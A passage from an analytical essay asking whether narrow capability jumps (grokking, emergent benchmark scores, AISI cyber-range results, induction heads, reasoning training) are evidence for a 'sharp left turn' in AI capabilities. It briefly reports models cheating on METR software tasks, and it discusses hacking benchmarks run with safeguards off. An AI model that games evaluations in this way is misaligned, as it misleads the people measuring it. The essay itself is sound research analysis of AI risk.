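| (a + b)³ | 30% | 30% | never |
| a³ + ab | 90% | never | never |

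The transplants helped with some operations closely related to addition but hurt performance on others. Familiar similarities between operations were poor predictors of what would transfer. Addition and subtraction could use each other's embeddings, but their processing layers were incompatible. The reverse was true of addition and multiplication. Power and colleagues had noted that, leaving out zero, multiplication modulo a prime has the same table as addition modulo one less than that prime, once the symbols are relabeled. This may explain why the processing layers carried over between addition and multiplication while the embeddings, which hold the labels, did not. Such equivalences also make tasks hard to count, since two operations with different names can have the same structure.

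Some of the failures are hard to interpret because the transplanted parts were frozen. When Furuta and colleagues froze processing layers that had grokked subtraction and retrained the embedding, the network still couldn't do subtraction. A failed transplant therefore doesn't prove that two operations have nothing in common, since the frozen part may be hard to build on. A fairer test of shared skill would let the whole network keep learning and compare its progress with that of a network trained from scratch.

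Other experiments also found mixed transfer between operations. Chou and colleagues froze networks that had grokked addition and trained only a simple final layer to read off subtraction. This layer did better on those networks than on networks that had learned addition under a different recipe, without grokking's delay. *NeuralGrok* (2025) used a helper network that adjusts each training update so that grokking comes sooner. A helper that had learned to speed up one operation gave limited help with others, even between addition and subtraction. Networks first trained on other operations still memorized subtraction well before they generalized.

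Even the successful transfers are not general gains, because each network needed training examples from the second task. The transfers show that learning one skill can reduce the training needed for another. To meet the novelty requirement, the second skill has to improve without any training of its own.

Training on several operations at once doesn't meet that requirement either, but it does show whether gains arrive together. Sharing a network is evidently not enough to make them do so. In *Spectral Edge Dynamics Reveal Functional Modes of Learning* (2026), one network with shared layers grokked addition at step 17,900, multiplication at step 24,800 and sums of squares at step 30,500. *Emergence in non-neural models* (2024) also reports different timing for two modular tasks, in a learning system that isn't a neural network. Furuta and colleagues did find mixtures in which every operation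 generalized, though mixing addition, subtraction and multiplication took more data than any of them needed alone.

In *Learning to grok*, He, Doshi and colleagues (2024) come closest to addressing unseen tasks. They built a family of tasks of the form ax + by, again with numbers that wrap around, in which each choice of a and b defines a different task. They trained transformers on some of these tasks and tested them on others, with worked examples in the input from which a network could infer the rule. Networks trained on few tasks could solve only those tasks, but networks trained on enough of them could also solve tasks they had not trained on. In deeper networks, this ability faded if training went on too long.

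This is real generalization to new tasks, but over a narrow range, since every task is a weighted sum of two numbers. The ability appeared when the researchers added more kinds of training task, which is how Pope expects generality to arise. The network did not become able to do the other tasks by training on just one.

Grokking on a single task therefore supports the most modest of the three grades of claim, which is evidence about one mechanism. An experimenter can use it to study how a general solution displaces a memorized one, and whether a trained behavior survives the change. To claim a partial analogue in a closed task world, they would need to start from a design closer to that of He and colleagues, but with task families that differ in more than two coefficients. They would also need to keep the set of training tasks fixed and show that the network's skill spreads beyond it.

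## What a jump on a single benchmark can show

Grokking happens in tiny networks, but a large language model's benchmark score can also jump from near zero to near perfect between one version and the next. Such a jump involves real subjects and strong systems, so it looks like a better starting point for an analogue of the sharp left turn than grokking on modular addition. It also needs more checking, because a score can jump while the underlying ability grows steadily, and even a real jump in ability may not extend beyond the benchmark.

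### Emergent abilities and the choice of score

Researchers argued about such jumps in 2022 and 2023. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if small models lack it and large ones have it, so that extrapolating from the small models' results would not have predicted it. For example, the accuracy of GPT-3 models on short arithmetic problems stayed near zero through several increases in size and then rose sharply.

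Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that much of the sharpness came from how researchers scored the answers. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of benchmarks, more than 92% of the apparent cases of emergent abilities occurred under two scoring rules, neither of which gives credit for a near miss. When they rescored GPT-3's arithmetic to give partial credit, the leaps became much smoother curves.

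This effect comes from multiplying probabilities. Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Suppose a correct answer is 20 tokens long, the scorer accepts it only if every token is right, and the model's mistakes are independent of each other. A model that gets each token right 80% of the time will get the whole answer right with probability 0.80²⁰, or about 1%. At 95% per token the figure is about 36%, and at 99% it is about 82%. Across these three cases, the average number of correct tokens rises only from 16 to 19 to 19.8 out of 20.

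Longer answers make the curve steeper. When answers are 100 tokens long, a model with 95% accuracy per token gets fewer than 1% of answers right, while a model with 99% accuracy gets 37% right. Real mistakes tend to cluster because one early mistake can cause later ones, so the actual curve is less steep than this calculation implies.

The scoring method doesn't explain every jump, though. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Zhengxiao Du and colleagues compared models by how well they had learned to predict text, instead of by size. On some benchmarks, scores stayed at chance level until the prediction error fell below a certain point, even when the researchers used smoother scoring. A jump under strict scoring could therefore reflect either a gradual or a sudden change in the model.

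Strict scoring is sometimes the right choice, because many useful or dangerous tasks require every part of the answer to be correct. A phone number with one wrong digit reaches the wrong person. For tasks like these, the jump from 1% to 82% is a real change in what the model can do in the world. But the models before and after the jump may differ only slightly inside, in which case an experimenter shouldn't be surprised if the model stays aligned. Scoring the same answers both strictly and with partial credit shows whether the underlying change was small or large.

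### Leaked questions, targeted training and unused ability

A score can also rise because the test questions or their answers got into the training data, which is called contamination. The usual check is to write new questions after the model is trained. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch announcement for the model of that name, includes one such check for ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, and an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 78.5%. On a version that used only flaws from the previous three months, they scored 39.0% and 5.5%.

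The drop suggests that both models' scores on the older questions were inflated, though the recent flaws may simply be harder to exploit. But the gap between the models grew from 21.5 points to 33.5. Contamination can therefore inflate scores without causing the improvement from one model to the next. It can even hide part of that improvement by pushing the older model close to the maximum score.

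Testing a model on new questions of the same type can't show whether its developer aimed the training at the benchmark. A company can legitimately train on thousands of problems that resemble the test, and its model will then do well on fresh problems of that type too. The gain is real but narrow. To detect this, someone else has to test the same ability in a different form. CAISI, the US government's center for testing AI models, did so with GLM-5.2, a Chinese model whose developer had placed its coding ability between those of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. On CAISI's own software engineering benchmark, GLM-5.2 scored well below the older Claude Opus 4.6. The cause may have been targeted training, contamination or a difference between the tests, but the result shows that scores on standard benchmarks can carry over poorly to other tests of the same ability.

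The opposite problem arises when the older model already had the ability but the test failed to bring it out. Models usually take agentic tests through a *harness*, the software that passes them each situation and carries out their chosen actions. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar games whose rules the player has to work out. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the same model scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that preserved its reasoning between moves.

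OpenAI had found a similar problem with GPT-5.6 Sol, which seemed slow and confused in these games, largely because the harness discarded its private reasoning after every action. Changing two settings tripled OpenAI's scores on the benchmark. An experimenter who changed the model and the settings together could mistake the effect of the settings for a jump in the model's capability.

A model's score also depends on how much computing each attempt is allowed. The Decoder reported that on an earlier hacking test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, results kept improving as models generated more tokens, and even the best models' scores had not leveled off. A comparison between versions is therefore fair only if both get the same computing budget or the experimenter reports scores at several budgets.

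Finally, models sometimes cheat, and the result depends on how the scorer treats that. A model's *time horizon* is the length of software task, measured in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR did not consider either number a robust measurement. Someone who scored an old model by the first rule and a new one by the second could report a 24-fold jump even if capability had not changed.

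### The AI Security Institute's hardest cyber range

In December 2026, AISI reported one of the clearest recent jumps on a single test. The test was Zero Energy, the hardest of AISI's *cyber ranges*, which are simulated computer networks that a model tries to break into. It has stronger security than its predecessors and no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it, while both newer models solved it in every completed run. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the counts as 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra and 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra.

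The conditions favored the models. AISI tested them with their cyber safeguards switched off, so the results don't describe the public versions. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. These conditions matter more for judging the danger to real companies than for comparing the models, provided that every model had the same head start.

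Eleven successes in a row are also too few to show that the model "always" succeeds. A model with a 76% success rate would still succeed eleven times in a row about once in twenty tries, and a count of completed runs leaves out any that did not finish. Even so, the difference from GPT-5.6 Sol is far too large for chance to explain.

Contamination is an unlikely explanation, because AISI spent five months building the network and the models solved it the first time they were tested on it. OpenAI could have trained them on hacking in general, though not on this network. The scoring rule probably makes the jump somewhat sharper. A model must complete a long chain of steps to solve a range, so the score behaves like the score on the 20-token answer.

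On an earlier AISI range with 32 steps, the size of the jump depends on whether we count steps or completed attacks. Blockport's *Claude Mythos completes simulated attack, solves 73% of CTFs* reports that Claude Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, a little over a third more than the next-best model's 16. Mythos also finished the whole range in 3 out of 10 attempts, which no model had done before.

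Other tests of the same skill rose less steeply between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. The security company Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that success on one set of simulated attacks rose from 27% to 59%. On real software and hardware, success rose from 14% to 63% on easy challenges and from 17% to 39% on hard ones, and neither model solved any of the most difficult challenges. This is a large gain in hacking ability. The jump from never succeeding to always succeeding happened on a test whose difficulty lay between the two models' abilities.

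### What else changed between the two models

OpenAI's launch table compares the same two models on dozens of benchmarks. This selection runs from the largest gain to the smallest:

| Benchmark | What it tests | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 | Working out unfamiliar games | 17.8% | 99.9% |
| Terminal-Bench Science | Scientific research on a computer | 22.4% | 64.6% |
| SRE-Bench | Working out what compiled software does | 55.9% | 88.0% |
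| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Programming and other command-line tasks | 37.3% | 57.9% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Very hard mathematics | 83.0% | 97.6% |
| HealthBench Professional | Medical questions | 60.5% | 63.4% |
| MedChemBench | Medicinal chemistry | 47.4% | 49.3% |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 94.6% | 96.0% |
| LifeSciBench | Life sciences | 59.9% | 60.3% |

The older model's ARC-AGI-3 score may partly reflect its settings, and The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that OpenAI revised five of its published metrics after the launch. Even so, the new model improved in several unrelated fields, including games and scientific computing, so the jump on the cyber range was not an isolated gain. But the improvement was very uneven. GPQA Diamond could hardly rise because it was already near its ceiling, but LifeSciBench barely moved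 despite having 40 points of room.

Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) found drops of 2 to 3 points in customer support, scientific programming and reasoning over long documents. The model also scored lower on a benchmark of paid work from 44 occupations. Both models scored 61 on Artificial Analysis' overall index, which combines many tests, even though one test went from complete failure to complete success.

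That tie is not a safe basis for a conclusion, though. Later the same month, Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026) placed another model 5 points above GPT-5.6 Sol and 1 point below GPT-6 Astra, so GPT-6 Astra was 6 points ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol. Whether general ability rose at all from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra depends on which tests go into the average.

The reverse happened with the next version. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra gained 5 points on the index over GPT-6 Astra. The success rate on the cyber range could not rise, because GPT-6 Astra had already solved it every time. Progress showed only in finer measures, with the median time to break in falling from 42.6 hours to 15.4 and the median cost from $429 to $168. A pass-or-fail test responds only while a model's ability passes through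 a narrow band, so an experimenter who relies on one such test will see a jump there and no change before or after it.

A more basic problem is that Claim 1 requires gains in domains that training did not optimize for, and OpenAI describes changes to every stage of training, including training aimed at professional work. Nobody outside the company can tell which gains in the table came from training in other domains and which the developers trained for directly. The case partly meets the breadth requirement, but the published results don't show whether it meets the novelty requirement.

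### How far one benchmark can stand for the rest

Benchmarks tend to rank models in similar but not identical orders, so an experimenter who tests models on one benchmark can only partly infer how they would rank on others. The research group Epoch AI measured this similarity using rank correlation, where 1 means that two benchmarks put the models in exactly the same order and 0 means that the two orders are unrelated. The median across pairs of benchmarks was 0.73. It was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and still 0.68 for pairs in different categories.

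These correlations are strong, but a model's rank on one benchmark can still differ a lot from its rank on another. A correlation of 0.68 means that one ranking accounts for only 46% of the variation in the other (0.68 squared is about 0.46). The correlations also come partly from comparing very old models with very new ones, and almost any test will rank a model from 2025 above one from 2019. Two successive versions of a model are much closer in ability, so their scores on one benchmark are a weaker guide to which will do better on another.

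Researchers summarize such correlations with *principal component analysis*, which looks for a few combined scores that capture most of the differences between models. The procedure goes like this:

1. Make a table with one row per model and one column per benchmark.
2. Rescale each column so that its average is 0 and its spread is 1. Otherwise a benchmark with widely scattered scores would dominate.
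3. Give each benchmark a weight and add up each model's weighted scores. Choose the weights that spread the models' totals out as far as possible, while keeping the sum of the squared weights at 1. This combined score is the first component.
4. Calculate how much of the total variation in the table the first component accounts for.
5. Remove the first component from the table and repeat the search on what is left to find the second component, and so on.

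Suppose a school does this with its pupils' marks. If pupils who are good at history are usually good at French and physics too, the first component will give every subject a positive weight and account for most of the variation. In the simplest case, where every pair of K subjects has the same positive correlation r, its share of the variation is (1 + (K − 1)r) / K. With ten subjects, that share is 73% if the correlation is 0.7, compared with 10% if the subjects are unrelated. Researchers call a component a *general factor* when it accounts for most of the variation and gives every test a positive weight.

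Language models also have a general factor of capability. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found that the first component accounts for about half of the variation in its data, with positive weights of similar size on mathematics, programming and science benchmarks. This supports using a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Epoch AI, the index combines 41 benchmarks and gives models more credit for doing well on harder ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) scores 130, and GPT-5 (2025) scores 150. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* puts GPT-5.6 Sol at 162 and GPT-6 Astra at 166. By this measure, general capability rose modestly in the step from never succeeding on AISI's range to always succeeding.

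Other researchers have found a larger share. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) cites a 2024 study in which Ilić and Gignac analyzed 591 models on 12 benchmarks and found that a general factor accounted for about 66% of the variation. They preferred to call this factor achievement rather than intelligence, because it resembled accumulated knowledge more than the ability to solve new problems. Krakauer's own analysis of 19 models on five benchmarks gives 90%. In tests of human intelligence, the figure is typically 40 to 60%.

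The numbers differ partly because the first component's share depends on the benchmarks and models in the table. Krakauer's five benchmarks are well-known tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming. Epoch AI's much larger set also includes tests of computer use and video understanding, and it has many gaps, which the researchers filled with estimates. So a share of 90% doesn't mean that 90% of a model's ability is general.

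Krakauer argues that the general factor has been shrinking as companies specialize their models. To show this, he divides the models by period and analyzes four benchmarks in each:

| Period | Models | Share of the first component |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

If the trend is real, one benchmark is becoming a worse guide to the others. But the last figure is weak evidence, as Krakauer acknowledges, because it is based on only four models. Randomly shuffled scores have no general factor, yet in the paper's test for chance results, with seven models and four benchmarks, they still produced a first component of 64% or more about one time in twenty. With only four models, this would happen more often. The earlier drop, from 92% to 80%, compares eight models with seven, so a few unusual models could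 account for much of it.

Krakauer also reports signs of trade-offs between abilities, but his method produces most of this pattern. After he removes the general factor from the five-benchmark data, seven of the ten pairs of benchmarks correlate negatively, and the average across all ten is −0.24. When five benchmarks have almost equal weights on the general factor, removing it makes what is left of each model's five scores add up to nearly zero. A model that is above average on one benchmark must then be below average on others, so the average correlation would be about −0.25 even without trade-offs. The positive correlations that remain are more informative. Competition mathematics still correlates with graduate-level science, and school arithmetic with short programming tasks, which suggests that models have a few broad groups of skills beneath the general factor.

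Epoch AI also found a second dimension, though it was only borderline significant. Models that score high on it are good at doing tasks on a computer but relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics. It is called "Claudiness" because the five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude. A high position on the general scale also doesn't guarantee that a model can do an employee's work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's staff. None met the organization's standard for an employee, including the two at the top of its index.

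### Deep and contingent worlds

A general factor describes the differences between models without explaining them. Epoch AI's article on Claudiness imagines two worlds that would both produce it.

In the *deep* world, a single underlying ability governs how well a model does on tasks that seem unrelated. Developers can improve a model only by raising that ability, which makes it better at everything. In the *contingent* world, models have many separate abilities, and developers have to work on each one individually. Customers want models that can do many things, so developers do all of that work for every new release.

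Suppose a company releases three models, which score 30%, 50% and 70% on law, and the same on medicine and programming. In the deep world, the company improved one ability twice. In the contingent world, it paid lawyers, doctors and programmers to write new training problems before each release. Both worlds produce the same table of scores, and therefore the same correlations and first component. No statistical analysis of the table can distinguish the two worlds, even with thousands of models.

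If the company cuts all its spending except on programming, law and medicine keep improving in the deep world, as long as programming practice raises the shared ability, but they stop improving in the contingent world. The sharp left turn needs something close to the deep world. Yudkowsky's common core is a version of that world, while Pope's claim that new domains require new data is closer to the contingent world.

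AI history contains examples of both. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, played better than any human but could do nothing else. Early large language models learned to predict ordinary web text and then outperformed specialized systems on many language tasks. Epoch AI sees Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic concentrated on agentic programming and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics. It considers developers' heavy spending on specialized training data somewhat stronger evidence, since they would need less of it if abilities spread easily. But they might buy such data even in the deep world, because training on one industry's tasks could help with many others.

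Epoch AI suggests testing models on something unusual that wasn't in their training and checking whether the scores still follow the general factor. If they do, developers can't have produced the correlation by training for each test separately. Such a test is hard to find because outsiders don't know what the models were trained on. Benchmarks on which top models do badly also tend to attract attention, so the known surprises are a biased sample.

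Even in the contingent world, AI could become dangerous across many domains, as long as developers keep paying for data in each. But the developers would choose each domain and could run alignment training in it as they went. A sharp left turn removes that opportunity because capabilities arrive in domains that nobody was working on. An experimenter who cites a strong general factor as evidence that a narrow jump was really general has assumed the deep world without testing for it.

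### Correlation between models and transfer within a model

Children with bigger feet read better, because older children have bigger feet and have had more schooling. But teaching a child to read doesn't make their feet grow. The correlation across children doesn't predict what happens when someone changes one of the two traits in a particular child.

The same problem applies to models. Suppose four models have had 1, 2, 3 and 4 units of general training, and each unit adds 20 points in both mathematics and law. The models score 20, 40, 60 and 80 in mathematics, and the same in law. The two scores are perfectly correlated, and a single component accounts for all the variation. Now suppose someone trains the second model only on mathematics until its mathematics score reaches 80. Based on the pattern across models, we would expect its law score to be 80 too. If the extra training improved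 only its mathematics, its law score will still be 40.

Release date has the same role here as age. Later models have generally had more computing power, more data and better training methods, all of which can raise many scores together. Krakauer tried to remove this influence by estimating how fast scores on each benchmark rose over time and keeping only how far each model scored above or below the trend. The first component's share fell from 90% to 77%, so release date does not fully explain the general factor. But models released in the same month still differ in size, data and budget. If a company spends twice as much as its rivals, its models may score higher on everything, whether or not skill in one domain helps in another.

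Weak correlation between models doesn't rule out transfer, either. If every company gave its models the same excellent mathematics training, and this greatly improved their legal reasoning, all the models would benefit equally. Principal component analysis would miss this transfer because it uses only the differences between models.

To measure transfer, an experimenter has to change only the training. They could take two identical copies of a model, train one on mathematics, and train the other for equally long on material that should teach it nothing new. Then they would test both on law with the same harness, scoring rule and computing budget. Any reliable difference in their law scores comes from the mathematics training. Some training studies have made such comparisons, and their results are much better evidence about cross-domain transfer than any correlation between finished models.

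## When acquiring one skill raises many others

A narrow jump in skill matters most when weakness in that skill was holding back many others. Someone who is both a good cook and an experienced nurse can't make much use of either skill at work in a country whose language they don't speak. A year of language lessons would make them more useful in both jobs without teaching them anything about cooking or nursing. A *bottleneck skill* is one whose absence holds back performance in many domains, so acquiring it improves performance in all of them. If AI systems have bottleneck skills, training in one domain could produce the general gain that Claim 1 describes.

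### Capability overhang

Krakovna and colleagues use this idea to explain how the optional Claim 1b could come true. In their account, a system improves smoothly at various skills, but its results in many domains depend on one skill it still lacks. The abilities it can't yet use form a *capability overhang*. When the system gains the missing skill, they all become much more effective, even though the abilities themselves haven't changed.

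The effect can be large because success rates on separate skills multiply. Suppose a model solves a task only if it knows the subject and can follow a long argument, and that the two are independent. It knows enough for 60% of law tasks, 70% of medical tasks and 80% of engineering tasks, but it can follow a long argument only 5% of the time. It therefore scores 3%, 3.5% and 4%. If training on mathematics raises the shared skill to 90%, the scores become 54%, 63% and 72%. The three gains have one cause and arrive together, as Claim 1a requires. The size of each gain depends on what the model already knew, so a model that knew no law would gain nothing on law tasks.

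Krakovna and colleagues suggest that the missing skill could be situational awareness, which would let a system use its understanding of its own training and deployment to make plans. It could also be a better way of learning from low-quality data. The skill might even emerge outside training, since a few worked examples in a prompt can bring out an ability that a model already has. In that case, alignment methods that adjust the model's weights could not act on the change.

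### Culture as the human bottleneck

The human leap may have been of this kind, since Pope attributes it to culture removing a bottleneck. Language is a natural candidate for the missing skill because it lets people teach things they can't demonstrate on the spot.

Soares lists a version of this among the objections he hears: humans outdid other animals simply because they invented culture, and nothing that arises within our existing culture can outdo us in the same way. He replies only that failing to believe in a hard problem is a sure way to avoid tackling it, which gives a skeptic no reason to change their mind.

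A better reply is that if culture explains the human leap, then one skill can raise many others, which supports the idea of a bottleneck. Language models already train on the products of human culture, but they could still lack something else whose absence holds them back in many domains, such as continual learning, which Patel and Douglas disagree about. Researchers can't rerun human history without language to see which abilities would disappear, but they can run a similar experiment on a neural network.

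### Induction heads

*In-context learning* is a model's ability to use earlier parts of its input to do better on later parts, with no change to its weights. For example, a model that reads "France: Paris, Japan: Tokyo, Kenya:" can infer that it should name a capital. In-context learning is a plausible bottleneck skill because it helps with text on any subject.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, proposed that most of this ability comes from one type of circuit. The circuit consists of two attention heads, which are components of a transformer that move information from earlier tokens to the current one. Suppose a story mentions "Ada Quill" and later "Ada" again:

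1. A head in an early layer adds to each token a record of the token before it. "Quill" now carries the information that it came after "Ada".
2. When "Ada" appears again, a head in a later layer looks for a token whose record matches "Ada", and finds "Quill". This second head is the *induction head*.
3. The induction head raises the probability that "Quill" comes next.

The rule works for any tokens, including random ones, so it is more than a table of memorized word pairs.

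The circuit appears abruptly. Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. Between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, this advantage rose from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4 and then stayed there. (A nat is a logarithmic unit of prediction error. An advantage of 0.4 nats means that the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at the later position.) The change produced a visible bump in the training loss, and induction heads formed in the same period. Models with only one layer can't form the two-step circuit, and they never learned much from context.

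Two interventions support a causal link between induction heads and in-context learning. When Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that a single layer was enough to form induction heads, one-layer models acquired in-context learning, and deeper models acquired it earlier. When they removed the induction heads from small attention-only models, almost all in-context learning disappeared. They had no removal results for their full-size models. They also warned that induction heads might share a cause with other mechanisms, since the heads may form when a model first learns to combine its layers.

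Later studies disagree about how much in-context learning depends on induction heads. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (Crosbie and Shutova, 2024) found that removing just 1% of these heads substantially reduced models' ability to learn a task from a few examples. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compared induction heads in 12 models with *function vector heads*, whose output encodes which task the examples demonstrate. The two groups barely overlap, but heads that score high on one measure tend to score fairly high on the other. Removing induction heads can therefore also remove heads that help encode the task, and the resulting loss can be wrongly attributed to induction.

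Yin and Steinhardt therefore removed induction heads while sparing the top function vector heads. In models with more than a billion parameters, this harmed learning from examples about as little as removing random heads did. Removing function vector heads while sparing induction heads still seriously harmed it. Induction heads mattered more for the gap in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens, at least in models above a certain size. The jump Olsson and colleagues saw was therefore real, but their score was a poor measure of the ability to learn new tasks.

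Induction heads might still be a necessary stepping stone, because Yin and Steinhardt saw many function vector heads start out as induction heads. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) tested this in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* by suppressing copying throughout training. They trained a one-billion-parameter model and ignored its errors on the 31.7% of tokens it could have predicted by copying. Its accuracy at repeating random sequences was 66% lower than a normally trained model's, and the sudden jump never happened.

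The model still learned tasks whose answers it could not copy, such as naming capitals. Across 34 such tasks, it averaged 19.5%, compared with 20.6% for the normal model. When the correct answer never appeared among the examples, it scored 22.1%, compared with 15.1% for the normal model. The two models learned these tasks at similar points in training.

The researchers also trained a third model in which they ignored the same number of positions, chosen at random. It copied almost as well as the normal one, so the effect did not come from having less training data. The suppression was incomplete, and both models scored low on many tasks, but the result suggests that induction heads are a bottleneck for copying and not for in-context learning as a whole. Their importance also depends on the architecture. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) reports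 that removing many of them does more harm in models that gain layers during training or reuse the same layers.

### Task-diversity thresholds

Krakovna and colleagues also suggest that capabilities could generalize widely if training produces a general method of learning that replaces rules of thumb for particular domains. Researchers have created small versions of this in closed task environments.

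Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022), in *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*, made thousands of tasks from a standard collection of handwritten digits. For each task, they scrambled the pixels in a different way and shuffled which label belongs to which digit. A transformer saw a series of labeled images from one task and had to label the next image. A network that has memorized its tasks fails on a new scrambling, but one that has learned how to learn can work out the new task from the labeled examples.

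What the network learned depended on how many tasks it trained on. With few tasks, it memorized them all, and more examples didn't help. With more tasks, it used the examples to identify which training task they came from. With at least 8,192 tasks and a large enough network, it could learn tasks it had never seen.

This ability extended beyond digits. Given 99 labeled examples, a network previously trained only on digits correctly classified 62% of clothing images and 53% of handwritten Japanese characters. Ordinary training on the same examples gave 51% and 38%, and guessing would give 10% on either task. The network did much worse on color photographs (19%) and house numbers (15%).

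A network can also learn the general method suddenly within a single training run. In one case, the loss hardly moved for about 35,000 steps and then dropped sharply. But Kirsch and colleagues removed the plateau by showing the network one task more often than the others, which gave it an easy start and made the change smooth. This kind of generality therefore doesn't require a sudden transition.

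*Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) uses a setting simple enough that the best possible answers can be calculated. Each task is a hidden list of eight numbers, w. The network sees up to 16 examples of inputs x with outputs y = w·x + noise, and has to predict the output for the next input. It is trained on a fixed set of tasks and tested on new ones.

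Two methods serve as reference points. The memorizing method assumes that w is one of the training tasks and averages them, giving more weight to those that fit the examples better. The general method, ridge regression, estimates w directly from the examples. With a single input, its estimate is Σxy / (Σx² + σ²), where σ² is the variance of the noise.

Suppose the only training tasks were lines with slopes 1 and 3, and the noise variance is 0.25. A new line passes through (1, 5) and (2, 10), so its true slope is 5 and the correct prediction at x = 3 is 15. Slope 3 fits these points far better than slope 1, so the memorizing method gives it nearly all the weight and predicts 9. Ridge regression estimates the slope as (5 + 20) / (5 + 0.25) = 4.76 and predicts 14.3.

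With up to about 64 training tasks, the network behaved like the memorizing method. As the number of tasks grew, its predictions moved smoothly towards those of ridge regression. More training on the same tasks made the network more specialized when the number of tasks was below a threshold, and better at new tasks when it was above. The threshold was between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, or between 2,048 and 4,096 in a smaller network.

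That reversal partly answers Pope's objection. Reaching the threshold takes more varied data, as Pope would expect. But beyond the threshold, an experimenter can keep the set of training tasks fixed and watch skill spread to tasks outside that set.

Later work qualifies this. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) reports that networks past the threshold also keep moving closer to the memorizing method, sometimes faster than they approach the general one, so generality could fade if training goes on long enough. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) may explain why studies differ, because it describes two thresholds. Past the first, memorizing is so slow that the general circuit forms first. The second depends on the network's capacity. A network between the two could generalize for a while and memorize later.

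The variety of tasks matters as well as their number. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025), each task is a direction in space, and the training directions fill a cap around one pole of a sphere. Networks could handle directions near the opposite pole only when the cap extended about 120° from its center. In three dimensions, a cap that size covers three quarters of the sphere.

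These experiments come close to a partial analogue of the sharp left turn within a closed set of tasks. Their main weakness is that all the tasks have the same format. Kirsch and colleagues went furthest by moving from digits to clothing, but in both cases the network sorts small images into ten classes.

### Step-by-step reasoning

In large models, the leading candidate for a bottleneck skill is long step-by-step reasoning. Developers often train it through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a model works on problems whose answers a program can check. The model writes out its reasoning before answering, and training reinforces whatever leads to correct answers. Most of the problems come from mathematics and programming, but checking one's work or abandoning a failed approach could help in many other fields. Krakovna and colleagues describe a related possibility,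 in which an explanation of how to reason step by step lets a model do a week's worth of thinking with the computation it once needed for a day's worth.

*Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025) shows that a few habits of reasoning can make a large difference to how much a model improves with training. The researchers trained two small models of similar size, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, on Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target, such as making 40 from 2, 6 and 7 by calculating 6 × 7 − 2. Both models started with similarly low scores and received identical training. Around step 30, Qwen began writing much longer answers and improved sharply. Qwen finished at about 60% and Llama at about 30%.

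Before training, Qwen already checked its work and backtracked from dead ends much more often than Llama. Gandhi and colleagues therefore gave Llama examples of these behaviors before the reinforcement learning, and it then matched Qwen. Examples with wrong answers worked just as well, as long as they showed the right behaviors. Examples of the same length filled with meaningless placeholders left Llama at 30 to 35%, so giving the model more room to write wasn't enough.

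This is good evidence that missing habits can hold back learning, although the researchers measured the effect only in Countdown. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) supports the overhang idea more directly. It concludes that models trained by reinforcement learning mainly learn when to use reasoning behaviors they already had. Models trained to imitate a stronger model's reasoning also learn or refine the behaviors themselves.

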